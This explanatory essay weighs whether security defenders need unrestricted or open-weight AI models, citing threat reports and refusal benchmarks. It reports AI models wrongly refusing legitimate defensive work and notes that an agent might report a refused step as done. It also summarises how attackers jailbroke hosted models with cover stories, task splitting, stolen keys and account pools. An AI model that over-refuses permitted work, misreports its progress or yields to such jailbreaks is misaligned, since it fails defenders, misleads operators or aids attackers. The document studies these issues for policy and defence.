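# Do defenders need unrestricted AI models?

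## What defenders ask of an AI model, and what "unrestricted" means

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what people can do with them so that the models do not help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to limit misuse, from training a model to decline certain requests to closing abusers' accounts. Safeguards also hinder defenders, the people whose job is to prevent, detect or study harm, because defenders handle the same material as the people they work against. Some defenders have concluded that they need capable models that do not refuse requests and that run on their own machines, and they give this as a reason for developers to publish their models for anyone to download.

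Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and are accessed over the internet. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter because its weights are public. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. Running a model on hardware the user controls is called self-hosting.

### One request, two senders

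Much of a security team's daily work resembles an attacker's. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) lists analysing malicious software to learn what it does, studying exploits (working methods of abusing a flaw) to judge how far the damage could spread, disabling whatever an intruder left behind to get back in, and scanning one's own systems for weaknesses. Defenders sometimes also exploit flaws themselves. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, regards asking an AI to exploit a bug as a key step in checking that the bug is real and worth repairing, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, a French news report of July 2026. Exploiting bugs is also part of the job of a red team, a group with permission to attack a system in order to test it.

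Other defenders have the same problem with different material. Content moderators sort threats, hate and sexual abuse from posts that merely resemble them. Biosecurity analysts at firms that make synthetic DNA compare customers' orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. Safety researchers test whether a new model could help with an attack. For that they often want a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that developers normally keep in-house. If the model refuses a test question, the researcher learns little about whether it could have answered.

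A developer cannot simply allow defenders' requests, because attackers can send the same ones. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) consider a request to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a public list of common kinds of flaw in web applications. A programmer might send it a week before release, and a thief who has copied the code might send it in the same words. The same list of flaws would be useful to both. Security people call such a request dual use because it serves both protection and attack. Linder and colleagues rate it as a minimal contribution to an attack, and rate it higher if the sender also asks for an exploit for each flaw, though Anley's careful defender would ask for those exploits next.

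It doesn't help much if the sender explains himself, either. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions (searching cloud storage for files that looked like passwords, copying them, then clearing the logs) under different opening lines. All three refused one and carried out the other. Because an attacker can easily make up an opening line, the researchers recommend that developers judge the technical content and disregard the stated purpose. That is sensible against liars, but it doesn't help a model tell the programmer from the thief. According to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the difference in the riskier security tasks lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and neither fact is in the prompt.

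### The layers of safeguards

Developers stack several safeguards on a hosted model, and a defender who complains of "restrictions" may have run into any of them.

The innermost layer is refusal in the strict sense, where the model itself declines a request because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to abuse, not how often the model refuses honest requests. Because the training shapes the model's weights, this layer is present wherever the model runs, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train or edit it out.

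Separate filters called classifiers form a second layer around the model. They can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces one such block from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It appeared as an error message with a link for requesting an adjustment. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after he registered.

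For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware or evading antivirus software
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and writing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find
- benign use, such as patching, reading logs and taking malware apart

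The classifiers should block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic sets the boundary with a "safety margin", accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. This margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A false refusal, meaning a refusal or classifier block of a legitimate request, can therefore happen in two ways. Sometimes the filter misclassifies a harmless prompt, which a better filter would fix. But when it stops an authorised penetration tester, it has classified the prompt correctly, and Anthropic intends the block until it has "better controls to limit access to known good actors". A more accurate filter wouldn't help this tester, who needs the provider to know who he is. The line between the two cases is also inconsistent. Anthropic's list includes malware reverse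 engineering among the benign uses, while its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, includes malware analysis in the work that the classifiers may interrupt.

Usage rules and account enforcement form a third layer, aimed at the user. A provider forbids certain uses, watches for them with automated tools and human reviewers, and bans offenders. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks for breaking its policies. Enforcement can also affect the inner layers. For example, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

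The last layer is data retention, in which the provider keeps prompts and responses so that it can look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, so that no single exchange looks alarming and only someone who can compare exchanges over time will see the pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, including data from organisations that previously had zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as an arrangement in which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. Retention never blocks a prompt, but it can keep a defender from sending one that contains a client's records or the details of an unrepaired flaw.

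### Three demands in one word

The word "unrestricted" covers at least three different wishes. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an essay in August 2026 that calls for more than one of them and partly separates them. Its central term is "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what one's AI may do. The essay distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how others treat it. It also says that a security team's AI should be at least on a par with its adversaries'.

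The first demand is for a model that does not refuse, but the strength of this demand varies. A researcher measuring dangerous abilities may want no refusals at all, while Cisco Talos accepts safeguards as long as the organisation using the model sets them.

A second demand is for a model that runs where the data is. According to Begeek, the team of Paolo Stagno, technical head of the vulnerability-research company CrowdFense, uses the leading models for reverse engineering but prefers local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits, because it fears that a sensitive flaw might leak into the cloud or end up in training data. A hosted model that never refused a request would not address that concern.

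The demand for a model as capable as the attacker's is the hardest of the three to define, since it depends on what attackers run. Cisco Talos believes that attackers can choose open-weight models with few restrictions, such as the Chinese GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If so, defenders can download the same files, and they mostly lack graphics processors and staff, both of which the essay lists among the drawbacks of self-hosting. If attackers instead jailbreak the best closed models, a defender with an open-weight model has a less capable model, though the gap may be small. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, ran their company's flaw-finding tool with each of eight models and counted how many of 15 already repaired bugs each could rediscover. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a narrow gap. This was a vendor's test on one small web application,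 so it is weak evidence about harder targets such as browsers or operating systems.

People understandably stop distinguishing the three requirements, because one model can meet them all. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it turned to GLM-5.2. According to LRQA's summary, the downloaded model was capable enough, let the company keep internal data on its own network and accepted every prompt.

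Other arrangements each meet some of the demands. A trusted-access programme loosens the safeguards on a hosted model for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI says its programme, Daybreak, does not remove all refusals or provide zero data retention by default. Anthropic's equivalent requires data retention, with exemptions for some organisations.

"A closed model in the customer's own cloud" can mean that the customer stores the logs or that it hosts the model itself. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, let the customer store the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys, but this does not change how the model behaves. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes the second arrangement, in which Gemini models run on certified hardware at the customer's site and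 all data stays there. Sambi (2026) announced a version of the underlying platform that is fully disconnected from outside networks. Running a closed model on site does not by itself loosen its restrictions, because its trained refusals remain.

| Arrangement | Does not refuse | Runs where the data is | As capable as the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | No, for work that resembles an attack | No | In raw ability yes, but safeguards withhold the strongest cyber functions |
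| Hosted model under trusted access | Partly: fewer refusals, but still some | No | Yes, up to the level that the provider approves |
| Closed model in the customer's own cloud or data centre | No, unless the provider also loosens the safeguards | Yes if the model runs there; only in part if just the logs do | Depends on which models the provider offers there |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Mostly, if the user picks or alters the model to suit | Yes | Level with attackers who use open weights; somewhat behind the best closed models |

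The last row is qualified with "mostly" because open-weight models can refuse too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 alongside two closed models and found that it refused some legitimate defensive requests, though fewer than the closed models did. Cisco Talos suggests two compromises. A team can rent machines from a company that runs the customer's chosen model without adding filters, or it can keep a hosted model for everyday work and send only the prompts it refuses to a smaller model under the team's own control.

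### The argument, premise by premise

Put at its fullest, the case for open release on defenders' behalf goes like this:

1. Safeguards refuse defenders legitimate work.
2. Safeguards do not hold attackers back to the same degree.
3. Some of the data that defenders handle cannot go to an outside provider.
4. Vetted access to closed models does not close the gap.
5. Therefore developers should release the weights of capable models openly.

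Hardly anyone denies outright that safeguards can block defensive work. OpenAI itself warned that Astra's safeguards could do so, and expected them to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. People disagree about how often this happens, which tasks it affects, and how much harm it does.

The second premise is hard to prove. Campbell, Kale and colleagues write that attackers with unaligned tools (models without safety training) face no such constraints, but all 2,390 prompts in their data came from defenders at a student competition, so the study assumed the comparison with attackers and didn't test it. The third premise is about law, contracts and caution, and would hold even if models never refused anything. The parties flatly disagree about the fourth. In June 2026 OpenAI said that its basic level of vetted access could handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive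 workflows". Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained in Begeek's report of inconsistent answers and of limits that changed almost daily, even in the programmes with loosened restrictions.

Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A release reaches attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can recall the copies. The argument also needs the premise that defenders would gain more from the release than attackers would, and perhaps the premise that existing open-weight models are not good enough for the job. Whether defenders would gain more is disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Anthropic had restricted that model because of its hacking ability. After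 a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by his claim but admitted to being nervous.

So a person can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject 5 without contradiction. Anthropic comes close to this position. It concedes that it blocks legitimate security work and that many regulated firms struggle with retention, and its answers are vetted access and customer-held logs. Cisco Talos accepts all three premises and advises security teams to use open-weight models, which is different from asking developers to release more of them.

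Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants the strongest closed models to be widely available to defenders, under monitoring, and also wants American open-weight releases. But his main reason for wanting the open releases is the supply chain. He fears that models under China's indirect control will execute commands on everyone's servers, so he would want American open weights even if trusted access were perfect. He grants that stronger open weights would give attackers more capability that no one could monitor, but he thinks the supply-chain danger is much larger.

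## The claim that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers

Safeguards could hinder defenders every day and still be worthwhile if they hindered attackers more. Anyone who argues for unrestricted models on defenders' behalf therefore has to show that safeguards hinder defenders more than they hinder attackers. AI companies' threat reports now give some evidence about the effect on attackers, and it only partly supports the claim.

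### The case for an asymmetry

In his essay for Cisco Talos, David Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" to describe how safeguards designed for the general public hold up defenders' legitimate security work. For example, if a hosted model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand while the intruder is still in the network. In Bianco's view, attackers avoid this penalty because they can download a model that seldom refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses more often.

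Bianco thinks the penalty was worth accepting until a few months ago, because the leading hosted models were far better at reasoning and writing code than open-weight ones. Since then, the hosted models' safeguards have become tighter and, he says, the open-weight models have closed most of the gap.

Campbell and colleagues make much the same argument and extend it to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent securing a server may fail at that step and report the job as done. An attacker building an agent can pick a model with no safety training, while a defender uses whatever the organisation allows.

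The researchers say in their discussion that attackers avoid safeguards by using unaligned tools, but in their conclusion they say that attackers jailbreak ordinary ones. The difference matters because an unaligned model can run on the attacker's own machine, where nobody monitors it. A jailbreak takes effort to find, may soon stop working, and happens on the provider's computers, where the provider can notice it.

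A better argument for the claim than either of these is that attackers have more options after a refusal. They lie about who they are, open accounts in bulk and use other people's logins, as the cases below show. A security consultant who did the same would break the provider's terms, probably the client's contract and, if the logins were stolen, the law. So even a safeguard that treated both identically would leave the defender with fewer ways to continue.

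### Putting numbers to it

A simple comparison makes the claim exact:

*Defenders' loss = share of work done on hosted models × false-refusal rate × cost of the delay*

*Attackers' loss = share of attackers who want hosted models × block rate × cost of switching*

"Switching" covers whatever a blocked attacker does next, whether that means rewording the request, logging in through another account or moving to another model.

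An example with assumed figures shows how safeguards could delay defenders more than attackers. If defenders do 80% of their work on hosted models, safeguards wrongly block 10% of that work, and each block delays them by two hours, they lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.16 hours per task, or 16 hours per 100 tasks. If half of the attackers want hosted models, safeguards block half of their requests, and a blocked attacker needs 15 minutes to find another way, attackers lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625 hours per task. That is about 6 hours per 100 tasks, less than half of what defenders lose.

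Now change only the cost of switching:

| Assumed cost of switching | Attackers' loss per 100 tasks | Defenders' loss per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 6 hours | 16 hours |
| 38 minutes | about 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 hours | 50 hours | 16 hours |

Other numbers can reverse the result too. If switching takes 15 minutes, a false-refusal rate just under 4% is enough. But attackers would still lose only 12.5 hours if all of them, instead of half, wanted hosted models, or if the block rate were 100%. Shares and rates can't exceed 100%, while switching could take anywhere from one minute to several months, so the claim depends mostly on switching time. Neither Bianco nor Campbell and colleagues estimate it. Bianco sensibly advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, but that supplies only one of the six numbers.

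The formula also obscures that "want" is broader than "use". If an attacker would prefer Claude but has settled for a weaker model because Anthropic keeps banning him, he still bears a burden that no provider will ever see.

Attackers may also have to bear the burden of switching only once. A group needs a lot of money and effort at the start to buy servers and learn to run its own model, but it then never meets a provider's block again, while a defender who stays on a hosted model still does. Over a long campaign, this favours Bianco's view. However, the drawbacks of self-hosting that he lists for defenders also apply to attackers, who must buy, rent or steal the same hardware.

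### What attackers are known to use

Several of the most capable attackers plainly have a use for hosted models, so safeguards can burden them too. If attackers had no use for these models, they would lose nothing to safeguards, and Bianco would be right without further argument.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code with the hosted model. Its operators built a framework that split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the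 tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve the move to the next stage.

Claude's training should have prevented this, but the operators got past it with a cover story and some careful prompting. They posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and each small job looked ordinary by itself. In Campbell and colleagues' data, by contrast, honest defenders were refused more often when their prompts stated a defensive role. Account enforcement hindered the operators more. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected.

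The GTG-1002 case therefore shows that safeguards place some burden on attackers, but not that the burden is large. A well-funded state group chose a model with safeguards, got most of its requests through and lost its accounts only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic does not report what the group did next, so the case can't be used to estimate the burden of switching to another model.

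Later cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including those of three groups that all worked on hosted Claude models. A Russian espionage group targeted Ukrainian and other European governments and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese-speaking team, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to break into companies and copy their customer records.

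Some of these attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to log in to a model, so the usage was billed to the keys' owners and the traffic appeared under their names. A French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

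Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar demand for hosted models among attackers. Google saw one China-linked group try a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another group pooled several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay. People don't go to this trouble for something they can easily do without, so the share of attackers who want hosted models is well above zero. But the same tools make switching accounts easier, since a group with a pool of accounts loses only the time it takes to move to the next one after a ban.

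Even some products that criminals buy to avoid the big AI providers depend on them. The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground toolkit for generating malware and phishing messages, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

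*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest data set. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to classify. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second.

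The rise is weak evidence that a year of bans did not scare dangerous users away. Guru and colleagues grant that better detection may explain some of the increase, and Anthropic devised the risk score itself. More importantly, the sample includes only people who chose Claude and got caught. A group that gave up on Claude in the second month and bought its own servers would not appear in the data for the tenth.

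### Where attackers go after a ban

Bianco writes that after the leading providers banned state-sponsored groups, "they simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". He does not name any of these groups or describe a specific case.

The closest support comes from OpenAI, and it concerns propaganda rather than hacking. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) revisits an earlier case in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan what China calls "cyber special operations", including a campaign against Japan's prime minister and the harassment of dissidents. According to OpenAI, the Chinese strategy for this work emphasises open-weight Chinese models that the operators run locally, which fits Bianco's claim well. Yet the two new operations in the report used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI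 doesn't allow access from China and the operators had to disguise their location. OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not determine the reason.

The evidence on hacking is more limited. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek is available as a hosted service or a download, so this doesn't show that they were self-hosting, but it suggests that attackers combine models rather than abandon one for another.

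OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models, and added in its 2026 report of the same name that they may use different models at different points in an operation. If one model refuses a request, someone who already has three open loses only the time it takes to paste the prompt into another.

A few actors have also turned up again on hosted models after a provider acted against them. A probably Russian influence operation came back to ChatGPT. According to Axios, Anthropic later flagged another actor that OpenAI had disrupted, so that actor seems to have used both companies' models. But the evidence comes only from hosted providers, which can see only their own users, so these two cases don't show how many others left hosted models for good.

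Traces from an attack don't settle the matter either, because investigators can sometimes tell that an AI helped write an exploit but not whose computers the AI ran on. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The signs were textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code. Google did not believe the group had used Gemini, but did not say which model the group had used.

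Bianco's claim about the move may be true of some groups, and China's stated preference for local models makes it plausible. But the evidence doesn't support it as a general account of what banned attackers do.

### What friction is worth

People who support safeguards can object that the formula only compares how many hours each side loses, even though everyone else benefits when an extortion gang loses hours. Safeguards could be worth having even if they burden defenders more, as long as each hour taken from an attacker prevented enough harm.

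The case against this claim is most convincing for unskilled attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had generated. A skilled programmer can write the code himself if Claude refuses, but this man perhaps could not, so a firm block might have ended his business. Guru and colleagues' data also support this view. Among the banned accounts, technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so low skill did not reliably keep people out of dangerous work.

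A small number of such people can change the result. If one blocked attacker in ten has no alternative and gives up a job worth ten hours, while the other nine still lose 15 minutes each, the average loss per block rises to about 74 minutes. Under the other figures assumed earlier, attackers then lose 31 hours per 100 tasks, almost twice as much as defenders, even though most of them are barely delayed. The two sides may be talking past each other because Bianco is thinking of this majority, while supporters of safeguards are thinking of the few who give up.

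A refusal can also remove part of an operation without ending it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked ChatGPT for help with malware one coding step at a time after it blocked their direct requests. They lost some time and perhaps little else. Anthropic reports that a pro-Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so he relied on anonymous sources and continued the propaganda without its most dangerous part, the accusations against named people.

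The formula also leaves out the attacker's risk of exposure. An attacker who uses a hosted model reveals his plans to a company that may be looking for them, and Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's victims because it was looking. Attackers can avoid this risk by running their own models. Providers therefore face a trade-off, since safeguards strict enough to make skilled groups switch to their own models would also prevent providers from detecting what those groups are doing.

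Some attackers seem to value access to the best models highly. A Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report wanted an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That is encouraging, but a company can only report the misuse it detects, and Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos.

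A counterargument is that determined groups get around every obstacle. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the company's threat analyst Sophie Cunningham compares setting standards to "whack-a-mole". Her colleague Jeff Crume calls it a losing battle that is still worth fighting, and points out that a single attacker who gets past the safeguards is enough. How much this matters depends on the harm. One success is enough if it causes a catastrophe, such as shutting down a national power grid. With ordinary ransomware, the number of gangs matters, and stopping half of them would spare many victims.

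Skilled attackers can also share their workarounds. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which give anyone who downloads them much of what a state-sponsored group had to build for itself a year earlier. Safeguards protect less well against unskilled attackers as such tools spread. Some protection remains while the tools call a hosted model, because the provider can cut off many users at once, as it could with the customers of Xanthorox. But these frameworks can also run on other models. If downloadable models become as good as hosted ones, switching will cost an attacker little more than the hardware, and Bianco's claim will be true of anyone who can afford it.

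## How often models refuse legitimate security work

The comparison of losses in the previous section assumed that safeguards wrongly block 10% of defenders' requests. Measured rates range from 0% to 100%, mostly because researchers tested different kinds of work. Models answer nearly every question about a log file, but several of the newest models refuse every request for an exploit.

### Two errors and one threshold

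A test that counts only how often a model helps with an attack would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. To detect this, in *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the false-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses as unsafe. They wrote "borderline" prompts that look malicious but are not. Many models answered these prompts while still refusing most requests for help with attacks, so the trade-off between refusing attacks and answering harmless prompts seemed small at the time.

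The opposite of over-refusal is harmful compliance, when a model helps with a malicious request. Later tests often report both errors. Campbell and colleagues cite FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark that measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology, includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse.

A filter that lets more defenders through tends to let more attackers through too. In the simplest case, the filter scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold the developer chooses. In security work, attackers' and defenders' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly, and lowering it blocks more of both. A better filter can stop more attackers while blocking fewer defenders by moving their scores apart, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who sends the same words.

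The numbers on each side matter as well. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1% are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

- 10,000 requests are malicious, and the filter blocks 9,500 of them
- 990,000 are legitimate, and the filter blocks 49,500 of them
- 49,500 of the 59,000 blocked requests, or about 84%, are therefore legitimate

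This filter's false-refusal rate is 5%, the share of honest requests it blocks. That differs from the share of blocked requests that are honest, which is about 84% and depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If 10% of requests were malicious, that share would fall to about 32%.

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones. It blocks 400 more malicious requests and 49,500 more legitimate ones, or about 124 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. That tradeoff might be good for requests that could help someone black out a city and very bad for requests about password guessing.

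An average also doesn't show whose requests are blocked. If security staff sent 100,000 of the legitimate requests and all 49,500 requests blocked by mistake were theirs, they would lose about half their requests, and no one else's legitimate requests would be blocked. A provider's figure for all its traffic can therefore be tiny while a benchmark's figure for security prompts is large, and both can be correct.

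### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was a single prompt and its answer. Defenders typed the prompts during an attack, whereas most benchmarks use prompts that researchers wrote. Because the competition had authorized the work, Campbell and colleagues counted every refusal as a mistake.

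The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, or 291. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Refusals included flat denials, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to use.

The refusal rate varied much more by task. It was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weak settings before an intruder finds them, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each task resembles an attack. That explanation fits malware analysis well but not hardening, which had the highest refusal rate even though it is among the most purely defensive security tasks.

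Vocabulary also seemed to affect refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but the researchers did not compare pairs of prompts that differed only in those words. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something riskier.

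Attack words also account for fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack word, and that these produced about 36 of the 291 refusals. Roughly seven in eight refusals came from prompts without one.

The researchers found further evidence for this when they trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that, given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, it ranks the refused one as more likely to be refused. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier using attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, hardly better than guessing. One using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. So the models were probably reacting to the meaning of the whole request,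 and a defender could not avoid refusals just by swapping a few words.

Refusals could have worse consequences for an AI agent that has to complete several steps. If an agent must analyse malware and then harden the machine, and the model refuses those steps at the competition's rates, both steps succeed 0.657 × 0.562 = 37% of the time. This assumes that the refusals are independent, but a model that refuses the first step may also be more likely to refuse the second. If the refusals overlapped as much as possible, both steps would succeed 56% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent gives up after one refusal. Its builders could have it rephrase the request or send the request to another model, though they would have to notice the failure.

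### How far to trust the competition figures

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, some of which also appear in helpful answers. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which an analyst would expect in almost any description of a suspicious file. The refusal figure for malware could therefore be too high.

To check the method, three of the researchers read 200 answers. They classed 35% as refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow, because the 200 answers almost certainly weren't a simple random sample. The phrase search flagged only 12.2% of the full data.

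Their 80% agreement figure lets us work out the errors. The readers accepted 65 of the 100 flagged answers as refusals and found 5 more among the 100 that the search had passed. If the sample was designed to contain equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, applying the same error rates to the full data gives about 189 real refusals among the 291 flagged answers and about 105 among the other 2,099. The total of 294 is almost exactly what the researchers reported. The overall rate may therefore be about right, even though about a third of the flagged answers were not refusals. The breakdowns by task and vocabulary are less reliable, because the errors may not be spread evenly.

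It is also unclear whether the refusals harmed the students. The paper's methods section describes an analysis correlating each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper doesn't report the result. A student who got a refusal could reword the prompt, search the web or ask a teammate.

The models are also old. All three date from 2024, before providers put strict cyber filters around their strongest models.

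### What newer models refuse

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested mid-2026 models on both attack and defence work. For the attack work, models tried to solve 39 hacking puzzles by breaking into a sandboxed program to find a hidden piece of text. For the defence work, they searched a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each model attempted every puzzle and question three times.

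| Model | Hacking puzzles refused | Log investigations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 |

An investigator searching logs could use any of these models and rarely meet a refusal. For an authorised tester, Fable 5 was useless, while the older GPT-5.5 was excellent and solved 94% of the puzzles. The researchers counted a refusal at any point in a log investigation but only in failed attempts at the puzzles, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the difference between the two columns. However, searching logs is the defensive task least like an attack, so these low rates are weak evidence of how often models would refuse malware analysis.

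In *CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues studied the work between those extremes. For each of 430 known vulnerabilities, they made three separate requests, asking the model to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (an input that shows the flaw is real, for instance by crashing the program), and write a working exploit.

Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become an attack. An over-long folder path that only crashes a text editor rates 1, and an input that already runs the attacker's commands rates 4. The researchers counted all the explanations as safe, along with the proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

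To test the ratings, the researchers gave two open-weight models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With a proof of concept rated 4, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. With one rated 3, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 17 of 24 tasks, up from 14, and the other model succeeded on 18, up from 11. The researchers saw usefulness to an attacker jump between ratings 2 and 3, which supports setting the threshold there.

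Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, because they would not write any proofs of concept, even harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest false-refusal rate of the five and refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate and, according to the published figures, refused nearly half of those requests.

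Saebo and colleagues combine the two errors in one score:

*Refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1*

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The crude rule "explain any flaw, build nothing" would score 0.733. Astra, the best closed model on this measure, scored 0.724, slightly worse than that rule, which ignores differences in risk within each kind of request.

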